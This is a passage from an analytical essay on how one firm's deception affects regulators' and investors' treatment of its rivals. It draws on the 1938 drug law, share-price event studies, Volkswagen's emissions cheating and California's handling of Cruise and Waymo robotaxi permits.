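The deaths did change the section on drugs. The drafters of 1933 had worked within the existing system, in which FDA acted after a violation, and Cavers believed that anything more ambitious was politically impossible. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, introduced a separate measure that barred new drugs from sale until the government had found them safe. The Senate passed it without debate, and a similar clause from the House went into the final act. The main bill had contained no such clause when the first patients died. Asterisk's reviewer writes that FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs before 1937, which may be true, since the agency could have wanted the power but left it out of a bill that was already in trouble.

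The same pattern recurred in 1962, though reformers did more to orchestrate it. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug reforms were failing when his subcommittee's staff leaked a story to the *Washington Post*. It was about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. The article appeared in July, and by October Congress had required drug makers to show that their products worked.

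#### Can the political account be wrong?

Kingdon's account can seem to fit any outcome. Someone in every regulated industry has a proposal ready, and whenever a law passes, an observer can conclude that the politics allowed it.

Defenders of the political account can answer by setting their test before they look at the result. They can ask whether a written bill with a sponsor existed before the exposure, and whether the new rules follow the old draft. By this test, most of the 1938 act supports their account, but the new-drug clause, which changed the industry most, contradicts it. The clause benefited from having a larger bill to join, but the Senate had already passed Copeland's separate measure, which suggests that a bad enough disaster can sometimes lead to a new proposal.

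Scandals that led to no law are also evidence. In 1937 FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, pointed out that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so. Those injuries had not led Congress to pass the bill. This supports the political account, but it is also consistent with the simpler explanation that a hundred deaths in two months attract more attention than the same number spread over years.

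### Where the three views part

| Point of disagreement | If regulator trust is shared | If each deceiver pays alone | If politics decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can regulators tell firms apart? | Not well enough. A rival's clean record counts for less after the exposure. | Yes, from each firm's record and from proofs that a deceiver cannot afford to copy. | Perhaps, but this has little influence on what lawmakers do. |
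| Do rules tighten for everyone? | Yes, after any serious exposure, even if nobody had a proposal ready. | No. Penalties and lasting restrictions fall on the deceiver. | Only if a proposal was waiting and enough politicians want it. |
| How long does the change last? | Until the industry has built up a long clean record, and possibly forever. | For the deceiver, until it earns back trust. For rivals, a short period of extra checks. | Attention fades in months, but a law stays until someone repeals it. |
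| Do rivals expose one another? | Seldom in public. They press each other in private or keep quiet. | Yes, because they gain the deceiver's business. | When a scandal would help them win or block a rule. |

If a regulator inspects honest firms more just after another firm's deception is exposed, it may have stopped trusting them, or it may be finding out which firms to trust. Once the honest firms pass, their approvals should return to the old speed if only the deceiver has lost the regulator's trust, but would stay slow if the whole industry has.

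Like the Superfund fee, the 1938 act covered a whole industry without implying distrust of every firm in it, since everyone knew which company had made the elixir. Deceptions exposed when no bill is pending are more informative. If trust is shared, reviews should still lengthen and inspections increase, but if politics decides, regulation of honest firms should barely change.

Rules can also outlast the distrust that helped to create them. The 1938 act was still the basis of FDA's work when Ballentine wrote in 1981, long after anyone had reason to be angry with Massengill. Approval times and inspection rates are therefore better evidence than a law's age of how long distrust lasts.

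Silence among rivals is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a company may be protecting its industry's name or may not know about the deception. Tulsa physicians, not competing drug makers, exposed the elixir by reporting deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison. Companies with higher standards had something to gain from tougher enforcement against careless competitors, and Cavers noticed more and more leading advertisers deciding that only FDA could control the "black sheep". But Cavers judged that most of these companies feared the new burdens more than they valued the advantage.

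## What happens to rivals when one firm is caught: the measurements

Since the 1980s, economists have used rivals' share prices to estimate what one company's trouble costs the rest of its industry. Most of this research concerns accidents, recalls and bankruptcies, though some newer work concerns false accounts. In most of the studies, the average rival loses a little, but some rivals gain.

### How an event study works

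An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. Shares rise and fall every day for reasons unrelated to the news, and much of that movement follows the stock market as a whole. The researcher therefore uses past prices to work out how a share usually moves with the market, and from that calculates the return to expect on the day of the news. The gap between the actual and the expected return is the abnormal return:

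abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift and b is how strongly it follows the market. In their study of chemical accidents, Barnett and King estimated a and b from the 254 trading days before each accident. They then added up the abnormal returns over several days, because investors may need time to absorb the news.

An example is Birch, the honest pump maker, on the day Alder is exposed. If a is zero and b is 1.2, Birch's shares normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%.

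| Trading day | Market return | Birch's expected return | Birch's actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of exposure | +0.5% | +0.6% | −1.4% | −2.0% |
| Next day | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.7% | −0.5% |

Birch's cumulative abnormal return is −2.5%. If investors had valued the company at $800 million, Alder's lie cost Birch's shareholders about $20 million. A negative figure for a rival means investors expect the contagion effect to outweigh the competitive effect, and a positive figure means the reverse.

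One such case is very weak evidence. In Barnett and King's data, five-day abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, so a company could easily lose 2.5% in a week when nothing relevant had happened. Researchers therefore average over many companies and events, and they have to discard any event that coincided with other important news.

### A recall result that did not hold up

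Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that rivals lost value when a company recalled a product. After a drug recall, a portfolio of 50 rival drug stocks fell by 1%. The effect looked stronger among carmakers, where General Motors lost more than Ford or Chrysler did when either of them announced a recall.

It is odd for a rival to lose more than the company with the defective cars, but overlapping recalls might explain it. Carmakers announce recalls often, and if General Motors recalled its own cars soon after Ford did, its loss could be mistaken for a spillover from Ford's recall. Overlaps also distort the estimate of how a company's shares normally move.

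*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly, 1988) reexamined the car data from an earlier paper of the same title. It reclassified the data and kept only recalls that did not overlap with another, which reduced the sample from 63 recalls to 29. According to *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis that reviews the dispute, the average loss to the recalling company shrank from 2.48% to 0.31%, too little to distinguish from chance. The effect on competitors was not significant either.

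A sample of 29 could miss a small effect. Stephan then examined 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016, and again found no average loss for the recalling company. The thesis did not measure the effect on rivals, but if investors barely react to the company with the defect, there is little loss to spread to its rivals. Stephan suggests that investors now expect recalls and allow for them in advance. These findings don't bear on the drug result, which came from different companies.

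Recalls are weak evidence about deception, because a company that reports a defect and fixes the cars is acting roughly as an honest company would.

### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied whether the disaster changed how investors reacted to later accidents at other companies. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and found 359 possible accidents. They excluded those with incomplete reports, those that hurt nobody, and those that coincided with other company news, as well as Bhopal itself, which they considered too extreme. They then measured how the remaining 92 accidents affected the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations.

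Before Bhopal, an average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1%, or about $11 million for a company worth $1 billion. After the chemical industry's trade association introduced Responsible Care, its program of safety and environmental codes, the loss fell to almost nothing.

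The figure for the years before Bhopal is the least reliable. Only about 4% of the observations come from that period, which implies roughly four accidents, compared with perhaps sixteen in the five years after Bhopal. The sample contains more than 30,000 observations, but hundreds of them come from the same few days, when chemical shares were moving together for many reasons. Reports from the time support the direction of the change. Insurance underwriters grew reluctant to cover any business associated with chemicals, and one broker said Bhopal had given them "an excuse to say no".

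Bhopal seems to have made investors more sensitive to each new accident at any firm. Accusations of misconduct may have a similar cumulative effect. University of Mannheim's *New study on capital market response to corporate misconduct* reports that Brigitte Wecker and Matthias Brauer found that earlier allegations against other firms had negative effects on firms accused later. Because the affected firms were themselves accused, the result does not show that innocent firms suffer.

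Fading memories of Bhopal do not seem to explain the fall in losses after 1989. Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model, and it made no significant difference. Before the program began, an accident at a member of the trade association harmed other firms more than an accident at a nonmember did. That extra harm disappeared once the program began, whereas fading memories would presumably have helped members and nonmembers alike.

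Members of the program were no better protected from other firms' accidents than nonmembers. Barnett and King compare members to neighbors who maintain a wall that contains their own damage. When a member's accident did less harm, every chemical company benefited, including those that had never paid for the program. Barnett and King could not explain why so many joined anyway. They mention that chemical companies are one another's best customers, so large buyers may have pressed their suppliers to join, but the evidence for this is anecdotal.

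### Whether the industry earned the change

Investors might have worried less about members' accidents because members had become safer, more open, or better at public relations. The record on pollution does not suggest much improvement. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) summarizes research by Lenox and Andrew King, published in 2000, that found no evidence that members cut their toxic emissions faster than nonmembers and weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. Members monitored their own compliance with the codes.

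Pollution differs from accidents, though, and companies can become more candid without becoming cleaner. Barnett and King lean toward greater candor as the explanation. The program's first code required companies to tell people living near a plant about its risks, and companies ran thousands of plant tours. Neighbors, investors and officials who already know that a plant handles dangerous gas learn less from a leak. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant still expected accidents but valued that the company had been "open and honest".

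The trade association also spent millions on advertising to humanize the industry and ran a "war room" to coordinate the response to accidents. Barnett and King did not measure how much any company disclosed, so good publicity could explain their results about as well as candor could.

The timing counts somewhat against the idea that the industry's word had earned more trust, because investors' reactions softened during the 1990s, before anyone outside the companies was checking their claims. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King describes how the industry, after some resistance, responded to the critical research by changing the program's leadership, bringing in third-party verification and setting up a way to discipline firms that fell short. Later research by King, Lenox and a colleague found that members had become more likely to have management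 systems that reduced toxic waste.

A regulator in 1995 would therefore have been wrong to treat investors' calm as evidence that members' reports had become more reliable. By contrast, the nuclear industry's institute had been inspecting its members' plants for more than a decade by then.

### When the firm at fault had lied

Before its 2015 emissions scandal, Volkswagen deceived regulators by fitting diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and made the pollution controls work properly only during them. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) measured how the scandal affected the other German carmakers.

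Bachmann and colleagues studied how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected car buyers rather than investors. They combined a difference-in-differences comparison with a demand model. The first takes the change in one group after an event and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that the event should have affected less. The second uses buyers' choices to infer how much they value each car. The study found that the scandal reduced the value buyers placed on the other German makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057, and that this spillover reduced those makers' annual sales by 34.6%.

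An earlier version by Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. It attributed most of the loss to damage to the reputation that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart shared with Volkswagen. Buyers who turned away from diesel added to the loss, while buyers who turned away from Volkswagen offset part of it. Contagion and competition were both present, as they were for Birch, but here contagion was much larger.

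These buyers seem to have judged carmakers partly by country, as if they had come to doubt German engineering in general. Regulators have less reason to do that. An official who has just learned that software can cheat an emissions test should want to retest every diesel, wherever its maker is based, but has no particular reason to doubt a German gasoline car. The buyers' reaction is therefore a poor guide to which companies a regulator would suspect, or how much.

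Accounting fraud misleads regulators as well as investors, because companies listed on US stock exchanges file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bocconi University's *It Doesn't Always Hurt When a Company in Your Industry Is Caught* summarizes a 2021 study by Ivana Naumovska and Dovev Lavie of 233 American software firms in the 1990s. The SEC took action against 16 of them for misrepresenting their finances. The accused firms lost an average of 30.84% of their value around the time of the accusation, and the others lost 1.98%.

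The 2% loss is much smaller than the 31% loss, but it falls on many companies. If an accused firm had 100 rivals of its own size, their combined loss would be more than six times that of the accused firm. In the worked example of hiding, the firm with the incident left its rivals to bear most of the lost trust, and these figures suggest that rivals' losses can be large in practice. Investors may have been right to doubt some firms in the 1.98% group, however, since a firm that nobody has accused may still have done the same thing.

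### Whether rivals lose because investors expect new rules

Investors could mark down a rival's shares because they think it may have lied too, or because they expect the government to tighten the rules for everyone. The drop in share price would directly measure the expected regulatory climate only in the second case.

Barnett and King thought investors might fear stricter regulation after a chemical accident. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, argue that accounting misconduct instead leads to guilt by association, as investors worry that similar companies have done similar things. They studied 84 cases from 2004 in which companies had to restate their accounts because of irregularities, and found that, among 725 other firms, those in the same industry as the culprit lost more value than those elsewhere. They point out that rules against false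 accounts rarely single out one industry, and that an earlier study found no rise in rivals' cost of capital after a restatement, although fear of regulation might be expected to raise it. An investment analyst told them that after one firm is caught, analysts check whether others "could also have possibly done similar things".

They also predicted that the suspicion would spread less when people could blame someone in particular, for instance because the company had fired employees over the misconduct or the government was already investigating it. Their results broadly supported their predictions. If a public investigation does focus the blame, regulators may protect a deceiver's rivals by dealing with it visibly. The outcome would then be close to what people expect when they think each deceiver bears the consequences alone.

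Paruchuri and Misangyi's evidence against a fear of regulation is stronger for accounting than for other fields. A drug company that falsifies data may well prompt new rules for drug companies, because the regulator it deceived oversees only a few industries. The Volkswagen study does not settle the question either, since most car buyers are not trying to forecast emissions policy.

### Rivals that gain

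Economists first learned clearly which rivals lose and which gain from research on bankruptcy. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that when a company announced bankruptcy, the combined value of its competitors fell by 1% on average. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in those where the bankrupt company's shares had usually moved with its competitors'. Both conditions suggest that the companies shared a weakness.

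When a company failed in an industry with few competitors and little debt, its rivals gained about 2.2%, according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this kind of research. The failed company's customers had few other places to go, and its rivals were strong enough to serve them. Lenders seem to make a similar distinction. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that companies pay more to borrow in the two years around a rival's bankruptcy, but the increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

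Goldman, Peyer and Stefanescu (2012), in *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals*, found that when a firm was accused of fraud, its rivals gained in less competitive industries and lost in competitive ones. Rivals were harmed more when the accusation was serious or when outsiders could not easily see into the rivals' finances. The finding about finances fits the view that honest companies can protect themselves with proof, since open books leave investors with less doubt.

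In the same study, rivals lost more when the accusation came if their shares had previously risen on the accused company's unexpectedly good earnings. This suggests that investors had been using the accused company's figures to judge its rivals, presumably because they read good earnings as good news for the whole industry. Part of those rivals' earlier gain may have rested on false accounts, so their later loss could be a correction rather than a punishment.

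Naumovska and Lavie found that software firms lost more the more their products overlapped with those of the accused, but only up to a point. Beyond that, greater overlap reduced the loss, and an average of 5.6 of the closest competitors benefited. The gain was clear only when the researchers sorted products into 464 narrow classes, and was much harder to see with 54 broad segments. Hedge funds and mutual funds, which can make the finer distinctions, bought shares in the closest competitors, while less informed investors sold software shares in general.

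A specialized regulator should resemble the hedge fund more than the casual investor, because it reads each company's files and knows which ones use the same methods. A close competitor is a good investment because it can win the accused firm's customers, but a regulator may see it as the most likely place to find the same problem. The company with the most to gain in the market may therefore also face the closest inspection.

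### What share prices leave out

A share price reflects how investors expect everyone who affects a company's profits to behave, including customers, lenders and regulators. Birch's shares can rise even though its approvals now take longer, if it wins enough of Alder's customers. Barnett and King acknowledge that their method did not let them observe what changed investors' expectations.

Most of these events did not involve lying to a regulator. A chemical fire or a bankruptcy can hurt rivals without anyone having lied. In 1982, someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and companies selling over-the-counter medicines lost a combined $4.06 billion in value, by one estimate that Barnett and King cite. The makers had deceived nobody, but shoppers and investors had a new reason to worry about medicines sold off the shelf.

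Abnormal returns also may not show the effect of a rule change that affects every company at once. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which imposed new duties on listed companies in general. If the law had lowered all their share prices equally, the market would have fallen by the same proportion, and no company would have shown an abnormal loss. Comparing firms in the culprit's industry with firms outside it, as Paruchuri and Misangyi did, would not have detected the effect either, because both groups would have fallen equally.

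Share prices over a few days can reflect only what investors expect, such as a slower regulator or a new law. Those expectations may be wrong, and the law may not come for years. Private companies such as Theranos and FTX have no public share price, so an event study could have measured only the effect on other companies.

A study could come closer to isolating the regulator's effect by dividing rivals according to how much they needed its approval. For example, Birch might have a new pump under review when Alder is exposed, while a third company, Cedar, sells similar pumps to the same hospitals but has no application pending. Nervous hospitals should hurt both companies. If Birch's shares fall further than Cedar's, the difference is better evidence than Birch's fall alone that investors expect the regulator to become slower or more suspicious. Only the regulator's own approvals, inspections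 and rules can confirm whether those investors are right.

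## Can a regulator tell firms apart? Cruise, Waymo and self-driving cars

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed two rival companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any time of day. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. CPUC (2023) announced both approvals in a single press release. Eleven weeks later another state agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had left out a crucial fact about an accident. California officials then had to decide what to do about Waymo, and their decisions measure the regulatory climate more directly than any share price does.

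Two state agencies divide the work. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The CPUC decides whether the company may carry paying passengers in them.

### The crash and the briefings

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian who had stepped into a downtown crossing against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car followed its usual routine of pulling out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

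Much of what outsiders know about Cruise's response comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that executives had spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, though the lawyers found no evidence that regulators saw it.

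At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director wrote in the company's chat that the car had moved again after stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it at the time, and he replied that he believed it was. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed its regulators that day.

Cruise had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole accident, including the dragging. Its staff decided to describe the accident, play the video and let it "speak for itself", and then answer questions. Their talking points for the DMV did not mention the dragging. When they played the video from an employee's home computer, the connection faltered. Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting thought they had played the full video, but one did not. The DMV maintained that the footage had ended when the car first stopped. A search of the computer could not establish how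 much had played.

That afternoon Cruise played the same video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials without technical trouble. The officials noticed that the car had moved again, had the video replayed as many as six times and asked about the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had never seen the full video, and one of them described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The full video was therefore enough for a viewer to understand what had happened.

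A Cruise employee told the CPUC about the accident by telephone and also did not mention the dragging. He said he had offered to play the video, but the CPUC's analyst said the employee had not. The commission formally requested the video on October 5, and Cruise sent it on October 19, the last day allowed.

The DMV asked for a full video on October 10. Three days later Cruise showed it a longer recording that omitted footage from the low front cameras, which had captured the dragging most clearly. Officials insisted on the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded it the same day. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official said that Cruise had misled them, and a Highway Patrol official told the company that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer information. According to Route Fifty, the DMV had learned of the missing footage from federal investigators.

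On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, though the company could still test cars with a human behind the wheel. The DMV said it acted because the car's behavior raised doubts about how Cruise's other cars would respond to a pedestrian, and because Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

### Between a lie and a silence

The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The day after the crash, Cruise sent the full video to the federal car-safety regulator, NHTSA, and it also played the video to city officials, which a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

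But some employees seem to have realized that the DMV had missed the dragging, and been glad. One interviewee remembered a colleague who had attended the meeting saying that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The officials left believing that the car had stopped and stayed where it was, whether because the video froze or because they looked away. Cruise knew otherwise and did not correct them, which is deception by omission even if nobody planned it.

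As in the worked example about hiding an incident, Cruise had a lot to gain from keeping quiet and having a short, reassuring meeting. The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) reported that Vogt was determined to establish the service across the country before Waymo did, and that GM executives had pressed Cruise about its processes.

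The lawyers' report has limits, since Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that it contained almost nothing about GM's role, although it did mention that Cruise first told NHTSA about the dragging in a written report at GM's urging. Smith thought Cruise most clearly wronged the public. Cruise decided not to correct its first press statement even after learning it was incomplete, and its head of communications said the company had no obligation to share anything with reporters.

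The written reports to NHTSA are harder to excuse than the meetings. A federal order required Cruise to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's reports of October 3 and October 11 did not mention the dragging, which first appeared in a report of November 3, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, explains that the omission made the first written report inaccurate, even though NHTSA received the video that same day. Cruise made the admission in a deal that let it avoid a trial, so no court tested the evidence of intent. The admission is still stronger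 evidence than the opposite conclusion from lawyers Cruise had hired.

### What it cost Cruise

Cruise's fines totaled about $2.1 million, far less than the $8 million it paid the injured woman. In June 2024 the CPUC imposed its maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024). NHTSA collected $1.5 million that September, and the criminal case added $500,000.

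Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise far more. It paused its driverless cars in every city, recalled all 950 of its driving systems and dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. For more than a year, GM's executives promised that the robotaxis would be back soon (Mathews, 2024). On December 10, 2024, GM stopped funding them, citing the considerable time and resources the business would need (GM, 2024). A robotaxi service is expensive even for a firm with a clean record, so the deception may have hastened a decision that GM would have reached anyway.

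The deal with prosecutors put Cruise under supervision for three years. NHTSA's order added at least two years of reports, due every 90 days, on where Cruise's cars drove, which traffic laws they broke and how the company judged their safety. These demands applied only to Cruise.

### Waymo's permits

On October 24, hours before the suspension, Vogt called the DMV's director to plead for more time. By his own account, he asked, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" If regulators trusted or distrusted the industry as a whole, Waymo should have suffered next.

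Waymo kept its permits, and on January 11, 2024, 79 days after suspending Cruise, the DMV allowed Waymo to run driverless cars in parts of Los Angeles and farther down the San Francisco Peninsula. Each time the DMV enlarged Waymo's territory, the company also needed the CPUC to approve a revised passenger safety plan before it could charge for rides there. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), CPUC (2025) and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) together give the dates.

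| What Waymo asked the CPUC for | Filed | Approved | Days | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | Dec. 12, 2022 | Aug. 10, 2023 | 241 | Not comparable |
| Los Angeles and more of the Peninsula | Jan. 19, 2024 | Mar. 1, 2024 | 42 | 5 |
| San José and nearby areas | Mar. 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 | 0 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | Jan. 28, 2026 | Aug. 14, 2026 | 198 | 2 |

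The first request took longer partly because the commissioners had to decide it themselves, while staff could approve the other three. Of those three, the one made soonest after Cruise's exposure was approved fastest. Waymo had made no request of the same kind before the scandal, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 42 days. The letters give the date of each DMV approval but not how long the DMV took.

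In February 2024 the CPUC suspended Waymo's application to expand its robotaxi service, pending further review, until June 19 at the latest. Waymo called this a standard procedural step, which seems right, since any application that staff do not approve within 30 days is suspended. Insurance Journal's *California Puts Waymo Robotaxi Expansion Application on Hold Until June 19* (2024) set the suspension against rising concern about the safety of driverless cars, and KTVU's *Waymo expansion request suspended in San Mateo and Los Angeles counties* connected it to complaints from local leaders and to an injured cyclist. The CPUC approved the application on March 1, and Waymo called the approval a "vote of confidence", according to Fortune's *Waymo hails 'vote of confidence' as California regulators authorize it to expand* (2024).

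The 2026 request is the best candidate for a delayed penalty, because it took more than four times as long as the 2024 one. After 93 days, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protected riders when something disrupted its whole service. The San Diego transit agency had raised a similar concern about disruption, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. Staff approved the request 91 days after Waymo replied. Neither question concerned Cruise, which had left the business more than a year earlier. The regulator seems to have been reacting to Waymo's own operations, and the request was also larger than the earlier ones.

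### Rules and data demands

Approvals are only one of the four measures of a regulatory climate, which also include inspections and data. The federal crash-reporting order, officials' main source of crash data, dates from 2021, so it did not result from the scandal. NHTSA's last amendment before the accident was in April 2023, and the order already covered Waymo when Cruise broke it. The order was still in force in 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described it. California's settlement did require extra collision reports, but only from Cruise.

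Enforcement is less clear-cut. Claims Journal reported that by June 2024 regulators were also heavily scrutinizing Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox because of crashes involving their cars. The crashes were reason enough for scrutiny, but Cruise's conduct may have made officials quicker to act on them, though we can't know how they would have responded without it. Bhopal seems to have had a similar effect on investors, making them more sensitive to later chemical accidents at other companies.

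Several local governments wanted more say over robotaxis, which a state bill, SB 915, would have given them. Los Angeles' transportation department argued in February 2024 that Waymo's expansion was premature until legislators had settled the bill. San Francisco's taxi drivers asked the CPUC to wait for new rules. CPUC staff rejected all five protests as attempts to reopen questions the commission had already decided. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150* stated that neither pending lawsuits nor pending legislation prevented approval of the expansion. The commissioners upheld the approval that June, and San Mateo County (2024) applied for a rehearing a month later.

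Local governments still had no such power in 2026, when San Diego's transit agency protested that cities and counties should have a say. The CPUC again declined to take up the argument, this time referring it to a rulemaking on self-driving cars whose docket number dates it to August 2025. A year later that proceeding was still open and, like FERC's abandoned proposal on candor, had not produced a rule that could change the regulatory climate.

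One change does seem to apply to every company. In 2024 the CPUC described the DMV as issuing a permit once it was satisfied that a company's cars were safe to operate on public roads. In 2026 the CPUC described the test as whether the cars posed an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury". The Cruise car had worsened the injuries of a woman whom another driver had already hit. The numbering of the DMV's regulations had changed too, so the department had evidently revised them.

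The CPUC did not explain the new wording, and the resemblance could be a coincidence. If the accident did prompt it, Waymo now has to meet a test shaped partly by another company's crash. Even then, the CPUC would have been responding more to the crash than to the silence afterward, and the test would do little harm to a company whose cars are careful around injured people. Avoiding "unreasonable risk" may even be easier than being "safe".

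Public opinion is the hardest part to judge. Five organizations protested against Waymo's expansion in 2024, none in 2025 and two in 2026. The CPUC received letters from 81 supporters in 2024, 23 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. They included groups for blind people, cyclists and the victims of drunk driving, which saw driverless cars as safer or easier to use. Such letters come from organizations with a stake in the outcome, so the counts are a poor guide to what most residents thought. They do show that organized opposition to Waymo in these proceedings did not grow after the scandal.

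### "All failures are shared as a group"

Three days after the suspension, Fortune (2023) quoted Reilly Brennan, an investor in transportation companies. He called it a paradox that in this industry each company's successes are its own, "but all failures are shared as a group". California regulators were focusing on Cruise at the time, but Brennan thought the crisis would affect every operator.

California's permit decisions do not support his claim. The DMV expanded Waymo's territory within three months and again in March and November 2025, while Cruise ended up with no robotaxi business. Arizona had also singled out one company earlier. Its governor suspended Uber's self-driving cars in 2018 after one killed a pedestrian, though the failure there was a fatal crash and not a misleading account of one.

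Brennan may have been closer to the truth about attention. Reporters and local officials raised concerns about self-driving cars in general when discussing Waymo's application, and one cyclist's injury became part of the story of its delay. He was also speaking as an investor, and investors and customers can blame an industry even when its regulator does not. Other German carmakers, for example, lost American buyers because of Volkswagen's cheating. The California case shows that a regulator's trust in an industry can differ from the public's.

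### Why California could separate the two

Each company held its own permits, so the DMV could stop Cruise without acting against Waymo. Only two companies were approved to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, so officials could deal with each one individually.

The defect was also specific to Cruise. Cruise's software had misidentified the type of collision, and Cruise recalled its own systems and wrote its own fix. A regulator could reasonably expect Waymo's software to have different faults. But all self-driving cars need a way to reach a safe stop after a crash, and Cruise told Route Fifty that California's regulations required one. A careful official would therefore have wanted to know whether Waymo's cars might also move with a person underneath.

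Having several regulators helped expose what Cruise had left out. Cruise briefed NHTSA and the DMV separately on the same accident, and the difference became obvious when the agencies compared what they had been told. Any company that gives agencies different amounts of information risks being caught this way each time. Waymo is subject to the same check, which gives officials some reason to rely on its word.

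In 2024 the DMV had already approved Waymo for San Francisco, and dozens of organizations wrote in its favor.

None of this shows that officials had found Waymo more candid. CPUC staff were not allowed to consider its candor in general. Once the DMV had approved a larger territory, they could only check whether Waymo's safety plan covered the required subjects, such as how passengers could call for help. The commission's rules bar protests based on policy objections to a request that follows its existing orders. An official who had lost faith in the whole industry would have had no lawful way to act on that in the proceeding. The 42-day approval is therefore good evidence that Waymo did not suffer, but weaker evidence that regulators can judge honesty firm by firm, because procedure accounts for part of the separation.

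The DMV had more freedom than the CPUC because it must be satisfied with the cars themselves. Its January 2024 decision is therefore the stronger sign of continued trust in Waymo, although both agencies relied largely on what the company had submitted.

Crash reports did little to help a regulator tell an honest company from a dishonest one. Cruise's first two were misleading because they read like complete accounts. Anyone comparing Cruise's paperwork with Waymo's on October 12, without the video, would have had no reason to trust Cruise less. When Cruise later reviewed its earlier reports, it found four more that needed additional details, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Even while punishing Cruise for an incomplete report, NHTSA relied on the company to find the others, and its order records Cruise's assurance that it had carried out the review in good faith.

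### Whether rivals challenged one another

No competitor caught Cruise. Waymo had no access to Cruise's video, which was available only to Cruise's staff and the officials they had shown it to. Cruise's owner, GM, which had its own money and reputation at stake, pushed for a fuller written account.

Anyone may protest a filing with the CPUC within 20 days, including on the ground that its data or analysis contain material errors or omissions. A competitor with proof that Waymo had hidden something could therefore have challenged its safety claims. No self-driving company protested in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the operators' trade group, wrote in support of Waymo in 2024 and praised its approach to passenger safety.

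The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance, representing an older kind of competitor, did challenge Waymo in 2024. It argued that Waymo's safety plan contained material omissions because it did not adequately address the effects on emergency crews and the general public, and that approval would expose people to unreasonable risks. The CPUC treated this as an argument about what its rules ought to require, since the plan only had to cover passengers. Taxi drivers had plenty to gain from stopping Waymo but no inside knowledge of its cars. Another robotaxi company would have understood the technology far better, but it would also have had to file the same kind of plan with the same officials.

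## Do stricter rules follow for everyone? Theranos and laboratory tests

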